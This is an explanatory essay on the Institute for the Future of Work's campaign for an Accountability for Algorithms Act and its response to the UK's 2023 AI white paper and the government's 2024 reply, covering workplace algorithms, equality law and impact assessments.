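# The Institute for the Future of Work's response to the UK's 2023 AI white paper

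## IFOW's proposals for regulating algorithms at work, 2018 to 2022

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) is an independent British research institute and registered charity that studies how technology changes work and working lives. From 2020 it campaigned for an Act of Parliament that would require employers and software developers to examine how an algorithm affects workers, both before and during its use. In its white paper of March 2023, the government instead asked existing regulators to apply five principles that were not backed by new law.

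In this debate, "algorithm" covers both software that learns from data, which most people would call AI, and simpler programs that follow fixed rules, so long as they make or inform significant decisions about people.

### Hiring, scheduling and monitoring by algorithm

Recruiters use software to rank applications, and some British employers had begun to use facial analysis software on job interviews by the time IFOW published *Announcing the IFOW Equality Task Force*. In it, IFOW asked whether equality law still offered enough protection.

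A typical ranking system starts from records of past applicants or staff. People at the vendor or the employer choose the records, the outcome that counts as success, and the facts about a person that the system may weigh. The software then finds the patterns that went with success in the old records and scores new applicants by them. If the outcome is promotion within three years and the firm has mostly promoted men, the system can learn to mark down career breaks and part-time work, even with the applicant's sex deleted from the file. In its executive briefing *An Accountability for Algorithms Act*, IFOW identified seven choices in the design and deployment of such tools where bias or existing inequality can skew the result. IFOW thought people should be accountable for these choices because people make them.

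Once someone has the job, other systems set their shifts and time and score their work. James Bloodworth, a journalist, told the inquiry behind the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work's *The New Frontier* (2021) that workers were told their productivity targets matched their colleagues' speed. He said they could not see the algorithm or check the claim, and could lose their jobs for missing the targets. Abigail Gilbert, then IFOW's head of research, described women who cancelled care responsibilities to accommodate last-minute shift scheduling, and disabled workers who quit or lost their jobs because they could not keep up.

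These are witnesses' accounts, and they do not show how common such treatment is. The worked examples in *Machine learning case studies*, which IFOW wrote for the task force, are weaker evidence because they use fictional companies and invented technical details, though these are modelled on real uses. They cover hiring, targeted job advertising and the monitoring of staff.

### What the law already required

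The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate on the basis of nine characteristics, including sex, race, age and disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A ranking system that penalises career breaks could well be indirect discrimination against women.

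Data protection law applies to the information an employer holds about a person. The UK kept its own version of the General Data Protection Regulation after Brexit. It requires employers to tell workers what data they collect and why, and to answer requests for copies. Employers must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. In 2020 the law also restricted decisions that a machine made without human involvement if they had legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

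So the law formally protected workers against much of what IFOW described. IFOW objected to how this protection worked in practice, starting with the audit tools that employers were buying to show that they complied.

### Why technical audits fell short

An audit tool compares a system's results across groups and reports a statistic. The best-known American yardstick is the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. If a tool shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 41 of every 100 women, the ratio is 41/50, or 0.82, and the tool passes. The Equality Act has no threshold above which a tool passes. A British tribunal would ask whether the practice puts women at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it, which a ratio cannot establish.

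IFOW reviewed tools of this kind in *Artificial intelligence in hiring*, published in April 2020, and found them "often inadequate" for ensuring compliance with UK equality law. *Regulating AI at work* later stated that the tools routinely imported American assumptions. DiversityQ's article on the research, *Rush to adopt new tech could see companies breaking equality law*, reported that an employer who relied on the tools might break British law without knowing it. Logan Graham, who led the research before he became an adviser on AI at 10 Downing Street, added that the tools could not fix many of the problems they detected.

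SCL's *Institute of Work* (2020), a news item for technology lawyers, highlighted a harder problem from the same report. Machine learning can sort people into groups that share a trait the Equality Act does not cover, and shut them out of jobs at scale. An audit that compares men with women and one ethnic group with another would find nothing wrong, and in many cases neither would a court. Better auditing would not solve this, because the limit is in the law as much as in the tools.

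In April 2020, IFOW was still proposing a modest remedy. It drafted an equality impact assessment built around four human decisions: which system to use, which training data to use, which outcome to predict and which variables to include. Employers would start the assessment before deploying a system and continue it afterwards, checking the actual effects. IFOW urged employers to do more than the law required, arguing that this would reduce the risk of legal claims and build trust, and it wanted regulators to issue detailed codes. Technical audits would remain part of this wider process. Six months later, IFOW was calling for compulsory measures.

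### "Mind the Gap"

The change came with the final report of the Equality Task Force, chaired by Helen Mountfield QC, a barrister who specialises in equality and constitutional law. IFOW had first outlined the group in an early discussion paper, *Equality through transition*, as a response to discrimination by machine learning. IFOW has said that members from the Alan Turing Institute, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission helped to develop the proposal. Their involvement gave it some expert backing, but staff who sit on a task force do not commit their regulators to its conclusions.

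The Institute for the Future of Work published *Mind the Gap* on 26 October 2020, a few months after an algorithm used to award A-level grades caused public outrage in England. The task force concluded that equality and data protection law gave too little protection and redress to people disadvantaged by algorithms.

The main complaint was about when the law applies. Mountfield later told the parliamentary inquiry that the Equality Act does not generally require employers or software designers to think about discrimination in advance. (Public bodies do have such a duty, and every employer must make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers.) For most private employers, the law takes effect after the harm, when somebody brings a claim, and to do that a person must first suspect that something happened. If an advertising system never shows a woman a vacancy, she gets no rejection that might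 make her suspicious. The TUC, the national union federation, described the same difficulty in *Technology Managing People* (2021), which discussed a case of online job advertising that marginalised women and treated finding out what had happened as a separate problem.

The task force also found that no single body oversaw AI at work. One regulator was responsible for equality and another for data, and neither had effective ways to influence the large data companies whose decisions shaped the tools. The parliamentary group later added that because algorithms classify people into groups, a worker who uses her individual right to see her own data may learn nothing about how her group fares compared with others.

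Most of this legal argument holds without statistics, because one can tell whether a duty to look ahead exists by reading the statute. Finding out how much unlawful discrimination went undetected because there was no such duty would require empirical evidence, which fictional case studies could not provide.

Anna Thomas, IFOW's director, argued that legislation was necessary in *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), an essay published by the Ada Lovelace Institute. The essay discussed the *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, which the government had commissioned from its advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Thomas disclosed that she had been one of the review's three independent advisers. She welcomed its call for earlier action and for a mandatory transparency duty on the public sector, but objected that it left private companies to guidance. "Voluntary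 guidance, coordination and self-regulation have not worked," she wrote, and she thought statutory guidance would fail too. Her evidence was IFOW's own case studies and a general statement that principles do not turn into practice. The opposing view was also reasonable. The review held that some principles apply across sectors, but that the details have to be worked out for each sector and use. A year later, the parliamentary group replied from IFOW's side that work is not a sector. Hospitals, warehouses and universities all hire people and set their hours.

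### The Accountability for Algorithms Act

IFOW's proposed Act would have placed its main duty on organisations that develop or deploy algorithmic systems, and on other important actors in the design process and supply chain. Each would itself have had to evaluate a system's effects on equality in advance, then make "reasonable adjustments" to remove unlawful discrimination and to advance equality of opportunity and fair outcomes. Employers already have a duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and IFOW's proposal would in effect have extended a similar duty to cover everyone an algorithm might disadvantage.

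The duty would apply above a threshold of risk that depended on context, and the assessment would continue throughout the system's life. When making strategic decisions, organisations would also have to consider whether they could reduce socio-economic and "postcode" disadvantage, which the existing list of protected characteristics does not include. The briefing does not define the threshold. A low one would cover every rota spreadsheet, while a high one might miss the small, repeated decisions about shifts and targets that the witnesses complained of.

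IFOW proposed that employers be required to record and report their use of algorithms in decisions at work, its purpose and its outcomes, and to disclose a summary of each impact assessment. People would have a free-standing right to know about both the technical design of these systems and the human decisions around it. Workers would have a right to reasonable involvement in developing and applying the systems.

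IFOW wanted unions, other collectives and charities to have a right to know on behalf of groups, so that they could make employers explain how their use of data affected equality. Prospect (2020), a union that had contributed to the task force, listed two further demands: digital access for unions to their members and potential members, and a statutory footing for union equality representatives, with specific rights to data. A union could then have compared outcomes across a workforce, which no single employee can do.

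A new forum of existing regulators, with extra money and powers, would have handled enforcement. It could run joint investigations and test cases, issue statutory guidance across the regulators' separate remits, and demand the full impact assessment, including its sources and methods. The briefing mentions no fines, but regulators could suspend an algorithm while they investigated. This would have been a strong power, because an employer that relies on one system for scheduling cannot easily do without it.

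### The parliamentary inquiry and its assessment model

From May to July 2021, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work ran an inquiry into AI and surveillance. It published its report, *The New Frontier*, that November, and the first recommendation was an Accountability for Algorithms Act. All-party parliamentary groups are informal groups of MPs and peers. They cannot make law, and the government does not have to respond to their reports.

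IFOW was closely involved in this inquiry. It acts as the group's secretariat, and the report lists it as strategic research partner. The group set up the inquiry partly in response to an IFOW report, *The Amazonian Era*, which Trust for London and the Open Society Foundation had supported, according to the *IFOW Newsletter May 2021*. Gilbert gave evidence, and the report quotes an IFOW trustee, Anne-Marie Imafidon. The group also accepted the evidence on the law from Mountfield, who had chaired IFOW's task force. The group's backing therefore shows that its three chairs, the Conservative MP David Davis, the Labour MP Clive Lewis and the Labour peer Jim Knight, were willing to endorse the plan, but it is poor evidence that anyone independent had tested it.

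The parliamentary group added detail to the algorithmic impact assessment and widened its purpose. In IFOW's briefing, the duty was about equality. The group kept a compulsory equality assessment but asked organisations to consider every significant effect on work and workers. Its model has four parts, illustrated here with a retailer that wants software to set its shifts.

Before buying the software, the retailer would identify the individuals and communities it might affect, with particular attention to vulnerable groups such as parents, carers, disabled staff and people on variable hours. The retailer would use this list to decide who takes part in the rest of the process, and would always treat workers as key stakeholders.

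It would then analyse the risks and possible ways to prevent them. The group offered IFOW's Good Work Charter as a checklist. Its ten headings are access to work, fair pay, fair conditions, equality, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing, support, participation and learning. For shift software, the retailer might ask whether short notice cuts into carers' earnings, or whether staff lose any say over their hours.

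The retailer and its supplier would then have to act on the findings by changing the system's design or how they govern it, for example by setting a minimum notice period in the software. They would also have to be open about the choices they made.

After launch, they would keep comparing predictions with results and respond to what they found. If carers were losing hours despite the notice period, the retailer would have to act again.

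The group wanted an element of independent evaluation but did not settle who would do it. It also wanted the statute to state the aim and basic requirements of an assessment and leave the method open, with a statutory code and sector guidance to fill in the rest. Regulators and industry would have worked out most of the standards, while the duty to do the assessment and act on it would have been law.

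A data protection impact assessment already does some of what the group's algorithmic impact assessment would do. An employer planning high-risk processing of staff data must assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, including discrimination, so the group overstated the gap when it wrote that corporations did not have to produce any assessment of how their algorithms affect their workforce. The two assessments still differ greatly. Data protection law puts the duty on whoever decides how and why to use personal data, usually the employer, whereas the algorithmic assessment would also bind designers and suppliers. It would be required when there was a significant effect on work, such as a change to pay or to access to a job. Employers have to seek the views of affected people on a data protection assessment only where appropriate, and need not publish it. Under the group's plan, workers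 would routinely take part and would have a right to see at least a summary.

Developers objected that full explanations could expose their intellectual property and let workers game the system. The group proposed layered disclosure, in which workers would get a clear account of the system's purpose, outcomes and impacts, and regulators could request the sensitive material. This addresses the concern about intellectual property better than the one about gaming, since workers who know exactly which metrics count can still change their behaviour to score well on them.

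The group cited TUC polling in which only 31 per cent of workers agreed that their workplace consulted staff before bringing in new technology. It also cited an IFOW survey of members of the shopworkers' union Usdaw, in which 49 per cent thought more consultation would produce better systems, which is less support than one might expect for a new legal right.

The group departed from IFOW's 2020 plan on enforcement. It proposed expanding the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the data protection, competition and communications regulators already worked together. The equality regulator and a planned enforcement body for employment rights would join the forum, which would gain powers to certify systems, suspend them and run supervised trials. The group also added rights to flexible working, to disconnect outside agreed hours and to reasonable notice of shifts. These rights directly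 addressed the complaints about scheduling, but they made a bill about accountability for software more like a general employment bill and gave employers more to oppose.

IFOW took some encouragement from the government's National AI Strategy of September 2021. By IFOW's account, the strategy set out three possible approaches to regulation, including the overarching cross-sector principles and rules that *Mind the Gap* had recommended. This did not commit the government to adopting them. Parliament never enacted the Accountability for Algorithms Act, and in March 2023, the month of the white paper, IFOW published its Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment as voluntary guidance for employers.

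## The white paper and IFOW's response, March to June 2023

IFOW launched its guidance for employers in the same week that the UK government set out its plans for AI. On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament as a white paper, a formal statement of policy. The government proposed five principles and no new law, and invited comments until 21 June.

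### The government's design

Under the white paper's principles, AI systems should be safe, secure, robust, fair, and suitably transparent and explainable. Someone should be accountable for each system, and people should be able to contest a harmful decision and seek redress. Existing regulators would interpret the principles in their own fields, mostly by issuing guidance, using the powers they already had.

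The government did not want to create an AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and clash with existing expert bodies. It also declined to label whole sectors or technologies as high risk, reasoning that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothing shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis.

At first, no law would oblige regulators to apply the principles. The government expected to introduce a duty to have due regard to them "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would then have to show that it had taken the principles into account, though it could still conclude that its field needed no action. Ministers would drop the idea if monitoring suggested that the duty was unnecessary. Some regulators had already told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles.

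A central team inside government would do the monitoring. It would also keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new risks, identify any that no regulator covered, and help regulators agree on joint guidance.

Ministers gave two main reasons for not legislating. They said rigid requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. They also wanted better evidence first, and cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, who had warned against rushing to regulate AI. This reasoning was stronger for large language models, which had come into wide use only months before, than for software that ranks job applicants or sets shifts. Employers had used such software for years, and witnesses had described it to the parliamentary inquiry in 2021.

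The government said little about such software. Donelan hoped that AI would free people from monotonous tasks. One case study described a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, that shortlists candidates automatically. In this example, the government would encourage the equality and data protection regulators to write joint guidance with the inspectorate that polices employment agencies. The guidance might suggest AI impact assessments and checks for bias, but the government left regulators to decide whether to recommend impact assessments. It also said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage".

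The white paper defined AI by its adaptivity, which comes from training on data, and its autonomy, the ability to make some decisions without a person's ongoing control. A rota program that follows fixed rules may not be adaptive, so the definition could exclude it, even though it can cut someone's hours just as sharply as an adaptive program. IFOW's own proposals covered both kinds of software.

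### IFOW's submission and its position at the time

IFOW responded to the consultation. An annex to the government's reply of February 2024, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, lists 207 named respondents to the online survey, with IFOW at number 97. No public copy of its answers is known. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) rounded up published responses on 27 June and linked to the TUC's and several others, but not to IFOW's. IFOW did not mention a submission in its *IFOW Newsletter July 2023* either. Accounts in which IFOW called the plans inadequate for the workplace and asked for statutory duties are plausible, but they cannot be checked against its submission. Evidence of what IFOW wanted that spring therefore has to come from its other statements.

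IFOW's earliest response, in the *IFOW Newsletter April 2023*, was mild. Published five days after the white paper, it said the government must build up the "capacity, resources and powers" of regulators and of the forum through which the digital regulators cooperate. IFOW wanted the effects on good work "forefronted rather than ignored", and it wanted the government's planned pilots to include in-depth impact assessments and give workers a share in governing the systems. It noted the statutory duty that the government anticipated and did not ask for a different one. On this evidence alone, IFOW wanted to strengthen the government's scheme rather than replace it.

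On 10 May, IFOW's director, Anna Thomas, gave evidence to the MPs examining the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, in a session shared with Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The bill would have replaced the data protection impact assessment with a more loosely defined assessment. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, Thomas recommended "a separate obligation to conduct an algorithmic impact assessment", at least for the workplace. It would keep the data protection elements, which she called essential, and add equality of opportunity and differences in outcome, such as who gets promoted.

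She also wanted employers to tell people in advance what AI they were using, how and why, if its effects passed a certain threshold. Employers would consult throughout the system's design and use and keep monitoring it, because AI changes and some effects are impossible to foresee. This is the clearest statement of an employer duty that IFOW made during the consultation period. But Thomas was answering questions about a data protection bill, and her evidence does not show what IFOW wrote in the survey six weeks later.

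IFOW also worked with the opposition Labour Party's shadow culture and digital team to write a set of principles for digital information at work. The *IFOW Newsletter June 2023* announced the principles and called for "appropriate workplace protections and obligations". The principles included early assessment to prevent harm, collective consultation over AI systems, access to a human being and clear written explanations of what a system does. Stephanie Peacock, a Labour MP, put them to the bill committee as an amendment, according to IFOW's case study *Digital Information Principles at Work*.

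IFOW's most important criticism of the white paper's structure appeared on a government website. By late June, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had published a portfolio of tools for checking AI systems. In its entry for the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, IFOW welcomed the idea that each regulator should work out what fairness means in its own field, but pointed out that work cuts across sectors and has "a common set of laws that are not all covered by regulators".

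The data protection, equality, and health and safety regulators each cover part of working life, but workers enforce much of employment law through individual claims. No regulator polices unfair dismissal, for example, so a worker who thinks her employer has sacked her unfairly has to take the employer to a tribunal herself. If the government addresses its principles only to regulators, nobody will apply them in areas that have no regulator. Giving regulators more money would not fix this, and neither would requiring them to have due regard to the principles.

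### The Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The rest of that entry describes the voluntary tool IFOW published in March. The Information Commissioner's Office paid for it, and the TUC's working group on AI commissioned a companion guide for union representatives, according to IFOW's *Good work recognised as a means for advancing responsible AI*.

An employer starts with a risk assessment based on context. It brings together its own people who are accountable for the system, and they record the main design choices and how they plan to introduce it. If they are buying the software, they ask the supplier a set of questions. They also decide whether the likely effects justify a full assessment.

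If so, the employer identifies everyone the system may affect, decides how to select the people to consult, and sets this out in a stakeholder engagement report.

The employer then analyses risks before the system goes live. With the workers it has selected, it maps the values at stake, reviews the design choices and writes "user journey stories" about how people would encounter the system. The analysis again uses IFOW's Good Work Charter as its framework, so it extends well beyond discrimination. It includes a technical audit, and the auditor must describe the results fully enough for workers to scrutinise them.

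The employer uses the resulting risk report to draw up a plan to reduce the harm. The plan can include changes to the software and new entitlements or rewards for workers. After launch, the employer keeps evaluating the system and acting on what it finds. IFOW encourages firms to set up a permanent forum where workforce representatives and the managers responsible for legal compliance monitor the system together and workers can contest its results.

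IFOW acknowledged that it had not specified how to choose a good technical auditor, even though its own research had found many audit tools inadequate, and that employers can only examine what software vendors disclose. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, called the tool "a major policy breakthrough" and added that uptake would be crucial. He was praising the design of the tool, which was then in its first version, and IFOW still expected to learn from putting it into practice.

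The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) offered employers a voluntary tool while asking Parliament for a legal duty, although Thomas had argued in 2020 that voluntary guidance did not work. IFOW had since repeated its call for an Accountability for Algorithms Act. The tool and the duty address different problems, because guidance helps employers who already want to follow it, and their workers probably need it least.

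IFOW hoped that responsible employers would push vendors to disclose more information by asking for it when they buy. But a single customer has little leverage if its competitors will buy the same product without asking. If the law required every employer to ask, a vendor that refused to answer would struggle to sell.

Having a method ready also made the legal proposal more credible, since employers could see roughly what compliance would involve. The 2021 inquiry had envisaged putting the duty in statute and the method in guidance. But IFOW's entry on the government's website presented the tool as consistent with ministers' wish to support innovation and avoid disproportionate burdens on business. A minister who preferred voluntary measures could cite that as a reason not to legislate.

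### An illustration: software that allocates shifts

A hypothetical home-care company with 400 carers buys a system that scores each carer on how often she accepts shifts at short notice, and offers new shifts to the highest scorers first. Carers with young children turn down more short-notice shifts. Nobody tells them that the score exists, and after three months they average 22 hours a week, while their colleagues average 30.

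Existing law covers some of this. The company would probably have to complete a data protection impact assessment, and the score may be indirect sex discrimination, because women do more childcare. But a carer would have to discover the score before she could bring a claim. The three possible approaches would add the following.

| Approach | Who has a new legal obligation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
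| Five principles without a statute | Nobody | Ministers ask regulators to apply the principles, probably through guidance |
| Duty to have due regard | Regulators | They must show that they considered the principles, and may decide to do nothing |
| Employer duty, as Thomas described it | The care company | It must tell carers about the system in advance, consult them, assess the effects on their work and keep monitoring |

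The principles could still help the carers. The data protection and equality regulators might issue joint guidance on rota software, and the company might respond by questioning the supplier and removing the short-notice score. But every step is optional, and if the regulators concentrated on recruitment, the government's own example, there might be no guidance on rota software.

A duty to have due regard would make the first step more likely. If a regulator ignored the principles, someone could ask a court to review its conduct. The challenge would probably fail if the regulator had considered rota software and chosen to spend its money elsewhere. In either case, the carers would have no new claim against their employer.

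Under an employer duty, the company would have to consult its carers before switching the system on, and parents could explain why they refuse late shifts. If the company still missed the problem, its monitoring should reveal the eight-hour gap, but it might not have to close it. A company could give notice, consult staff, complete the assessment, file the results and keep using the score. IFOW's 2020 proposal had addressed this by also requiring organisations to make adjustments, so that requirement is at least as important as the assessment.

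The example also shows a weakness in the government's plan to legislate only if monitoring showed a need. The central team would have relied on information from industry, regulators and civil society. Carers who do not know about a score will not complain about it, and the team could have taken the lack of complaints as a sign that the approach was working.

### Business groups, duplicated rules and the TUC

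According to the UK government, industry strongly supported starting without legislation because this meant more flexibility and fewer burdens. Ministers worried especially about small companies, which often cannot afford both to study complex rules and to develop products. The same concern applies to an employer duty, because a large care company can hold workshops and commission an audit, but a business with nine staff probably cannot. The effect on small employers would therefore depend heavily on the threshold that Thomas mentioned.

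Business groups asked for clearer and better coordinated regulation. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body, backed a flexible approach but warned that firms needed more detail on how it would work in practice (*ICAEW urges clarity in AI regulatory consultation*, 2023). UK Finance (2023), which represents banks, wanted regulators to coordinate so that sectors competed on equal terms. It also urged care over any duty on regulators to have due regard, because they already have statutory duties and need to stay independent.

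That last concern does not apply to IFOW's proposal, since a duty on employers need not specify how regulators should weigh their responsibilities. A single rule for all employers would also help create a level playing field. The two groups' reasons for caution about the government's duty do not apply to IFOW's, though neither group was arguing for a rule of that kind.

Duplication is a harder problem for IFOW. The UK government recorded that respondents across the consultation were concerned that new AI rules should not repeat or contradict existing law. The care company's data protection and algorithmic impact assessments would partly overlap. Thomas wanted the new assessment to include the data protection elements, which suggests a single process, but she also called the obligation "separate". Parliament could avoid most of the repetition by allowing one document to satisfy both laws.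 Assessing effects on hours and promotion, and routinely consulting workers, would still be new requirements. Duplication is therefore a better reason to draft the duty carefully than to reject it.

Few respondents seem to have shared IFOW's view of who should carry the duty. In its summary, the government wrote that "a couple" of respondents, which it defined as two, said any AI duties should fall on those operating in the market and not on regulators. It did not name them, so it is unclear whether IFOW was one of them. Others asked for AI legislation in general terms, and some of them may have had employers in mind.

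The TUC was IFOW's closest ally, though it put more weight on bargaining. Its *Consultation response to AI White Paper* called the proposals inadequate and objected that they made no specific provision for the workplace. The TUC (2023) wanted unions to have a statutory right to be consulted when employers introduce high-risk AI. It also wanted unions to have physical and digital access to workplaces, collective bargaining to cover new technology, and public money to train union representatives.

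At the care company, a union with these rights could have negotiated over the short-notice score before the system went live, and would have had more power to insist on a change than individual carers answering a consultation. But most private-sector workers in Britain do not belong to a union. IFOW's process could cover them too, although their employer would run it.

The TUC also warned that Britain risked becoming an international outlier, and cited the United States, Canada and the European Union. The EU was the best comparison, because its AI Act, then in its final negotiations, would place legal duties on private companies, including those that use AI to hire and manage staff. The other two examples were weaker, because the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not binding, and Canada's compulsory algorithmic impact assessments apply to federal government bodies, not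 private employers.

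## The government's reply, February 2024

The government published its reply to the consultation on 6 February 2024, according to the law firm Freshfields. Ministers left the five principles without statutory backing and proposed no legal duty for employers. They considered binding rules only for the few companies that build the most capable AI models.

### How officials analysed the responses

The UK government received 409 written responses to its 33 questions. Officials discarded 50 as duplicates, blanks or spam. The remaining 359 included 84 emails that did not address the questions directly, so officials used them in the written summaries but left them out of the counts. Any proportion in the reply is therefore based on at most 275 responses, and fewer where people skipped a question.

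The government described the proportions of respondents in words and published few numbers. It defined "most" as a substantial majority, "many" as a large number but not over half, and "some" as between a tenth and a fifth. It warned that the respondents might not represent public opinion. A number of creative organisations had sent identical or very similar answers about copyright. The largest category combined businesses, trade associations and trade unions, which hides any disagreement between employers and unions.

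### What respondents wanted

The government asked whether a duty to have due regard to the principles would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Its main summary says "most" respondents agreed, but its question-by-question annex says "over half", which is the safer reading. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources and skills to carry out the duty. Around a third wanted additional, targeted legal measures, and many suggested giving regulators wider powers, particularly to investigate. Others feared that rushing in a duty would disrupt regulation and innovation, and wanted to try the principles without a duty first.

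Over half of respondents ("most" in the main summary) also called the existing ways to challenge harm from AI inadequate. They said people often cannot tell when AI has harmed them, and that the cost of going to court puts many off. Many wanted the government to clarify legal rights, often through guidance from regulators, while some preferred new statutory requirements. Some wanted a central body to handle complaints, such as an AI ombudsman.

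A few respondents asked for clearer routes to collective action. ITPro's *All-party group calls for better worker protections against AI* reported a similar request in 2021 from the parliamentary group on the future of work, which proposed letting unions take legal action on their members' behalf. But the consultation covered every kind of harm from AI, and complaints about the cost of litigation came particularly from people worried about copyright, so the answers are weaker evidence about employment tribunals than they first appear.

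The main summary and the annex differ more seriously on whether respondents thought existing law would allocate responsibility for AI fairly. The government reported in the main summary that a majority disagreed, but wrote in the annex that most "either disagreed or neither agreed nor disagreed", which could be true even if fewer than half disagreed. Some respondents mentioned gaps in employment law, and around a quarter of those who suggested improvements wanted new legislation or powers for regulators.

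Respondents mentioned impact assessments mainly when answering a question about "non-regulatory tools", and some named them as a good way to identify risks. Because the question left regulation out, we can infer little from the answers about how many people would have supported a compulsory assessment. A small number still asked for legal requirements for high-risk uses. Nearly half of the organisations that described their own practice said they already assessed the risks of AI, but the government did not report how many of them looked at effects on their staff.

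### The decision and the reasons for it

The UK government left the principles non-statutory and promised to keep this under review. As in the white paper, it expected to introduce the duty on regulators later if a review showed a need. In explaining the decision, it wrote that "many" respondents saw potential benefits in a duty. Its own definitions limit "many" to half of respondents or fewer, but over half of those who answered the question had agreed.

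Ministers had reasonable grounds for caution. Nearly all respondents thought existing regulators were best placed to apply the principles, and over half thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators applied them well. The government repeated its main arguments from the white paper that risk depends on how people use a system and that early laws could hold back innovation. It also wanted to be able to adjust the scheme while setting it up.

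Some regulators were also acting without a new duty. The data protection regulator, for example, had added fairness to its guidance on AI. The government asked 14 bodies, including the data protection, equality, and health and safety regulators, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. It would use these plans, and a review of regulators' powers, to decide whether to legislate. The list did not include the inspectorate for employment agencies, although the white paper had given that inspectorate a role in an example about recruitment.

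These arguments are most persuasive against an immediate duty on regulators, since a legal duty to consider the principles adds little for a regulator that already applies them. They are less persuasive against a duty on employers, because a plan from the equality regulator does not oblige a company to examine its software, and no regulator would write a plan for the parts of employment law that workers enforce themselves.

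### Binding rules for the most capable models

The government took a different view of what it called highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced ones then available. Products in healthcare, banking and recruitment can all use the same model, so a single flaw can cause harm in all of them, and no one regulator is responsible for it. Existing laws mostly apply to the organisation that uses a product, which may be unable to find or fix a fault in the underlying model.

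The UK government therefore expected that every country would eventually want binding rules for the developers of these models. It suggested identifying the models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of what they can do. Developers might then have to disclose information about training data, manage risks and act against unfair bias. But ministers would legislate only if voluntary commitments and existing powers proved inadequate and legislation could reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition. IFOW's *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (December 2025) described a standalone AI bill as "postponed indefinitely".

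The government illustrated the problem with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a tool that shortlists job applicants. The supplier built the tool on a foreign company's model, which was trained on biased employment records. A rejected applicant, Ms Smith, brings a discrimination claim, and the investigation shows that the tool discriminates. The accountancy firm would commonly be liable, even if the supplier or the model's developer could have prevented the harm more easily.

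IFOW had also wanted duties on developers and suppliers, so it agreed with the government about part of the problem. But the possible new rules would apply only to developers of the most capable models. They would not cover a ranking system trained on one employer's old records or the home-care company's rota software. Count Your Pennies would have no new obligation to check its tool before rejecting anyone.

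### Three paragraphs on workers

The reply has a short passage on preparing workers for an economy that uses AI. In it, the UK government accepted that AI can create or worsen risks such as workplace surveillance and discrimination in recruitment. It wrote that growth "must not be at the expense of employment rights and protections for workers". To protect workers, it relied on existing employment law and its enforcement, including the specialist tribunals, and called this system robust. The only new measure was a promise of updated guidance on AI in "HR and recruitment" by spring 2024.

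The other two paragraphs are about skills and jobs. The government listed £290 million of spending on AI skills and talent since 2018 and £3.8 billion for higher and further education. Training may help someone whose job changes or disappears, but it does little for a carer who loses shifts because of a score she has never seen.

Tribunals can help people only after they find out they have been scored. IFOW raised this complaint in 2020, and it was common in the consultation. The government acknowledged the wider problem and said it was still studying how people could obtain redress. It also said its data protection bill would let organisations fully automate significant decisions in more circumstances. People would still receive information about these decisions and could contest them or ask for a human to intervene.

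### How the government used IFOW's survey

In a footnote to the passage on jobs, the government wrote that IFOW's own research had found that adopting AI and robotics had a positive net effect on skills and job creation in UK firms, and that the benefits for jobs and job quality were linked to "levels of readiness within a firm".

For the research, James Hayton and three colleagues combined a survey of more than 1,000 UK firms with other sources to examine why firms adopt AI and what happens to work when they do. The Nuffield Foundation funded it as part of a review led by Sir Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of IFOW. IFOW's *Launch of major report* (2023) summarised the results as net job creation and a net positive effect on skills. Job quality also improved on balance, but this depended on "regional innovation readiness", which includes things like local education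 and infrastructure, and on managers involving staff closely, which led to more positive views of the technology.

The government reported the direction of the results correctly and mentioned a condition, so it did not distort the survey. But it described readiness as a characteristic of firms, while IFOW's summary described it as a characteristic of regions, where public investment matters. It also left out the finding on worker involvement, which was the closest to IFOW's case for consultation. Including it would have raised the question of why the government had no plans to require consultation.

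The footnote also omitted the warning in IFOW's *Adoption of AI in UK Firms* (2023) that badly handled automation could deepen regional and demographic inequalities and seriously erode job quality. At the paper's launch, Anna Thomas urged the government to "regulate, legislate and invest". A footnote need not repeat an organisation's policy demands, but the warning was one of the conclusions IFOW drew from the evidence.

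The survey could not have settled the argument about regulation. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing already, or may take business from competitors that then cut jobs. A net gain in jobs can also coexist with losses for particular groups, and it does not measure how often software treats someone unlawfully.

### The recruitment guidance of March 2024

The UK government published the promised guidance, *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, on 25 March 2024. It is for organisations that buy AI tools to find, screen, interview and select job applicants. The listed contributors include the data protection and equality regulators, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a disability charity and bodies representing recruiters and HR staff, but no trade union. Ministers had promised guidance on HR as well as recruitment, but the document does not cover software that sets shifts, monitors performance or selects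 people for dismissal.

The guidance recommends that an employer complete an impact assessment before buying a system, to identify the likely risks of that kind of tool, and again after purchase but before full use, because the actual product may behave differently. In one example, an employer planning to buy a chatbot realises that visually impaired applicants may struggle with text, so it chooses one that can read its messages aloud. It then runs a pilot, asks visually impaired people for their views and updates the assessment.

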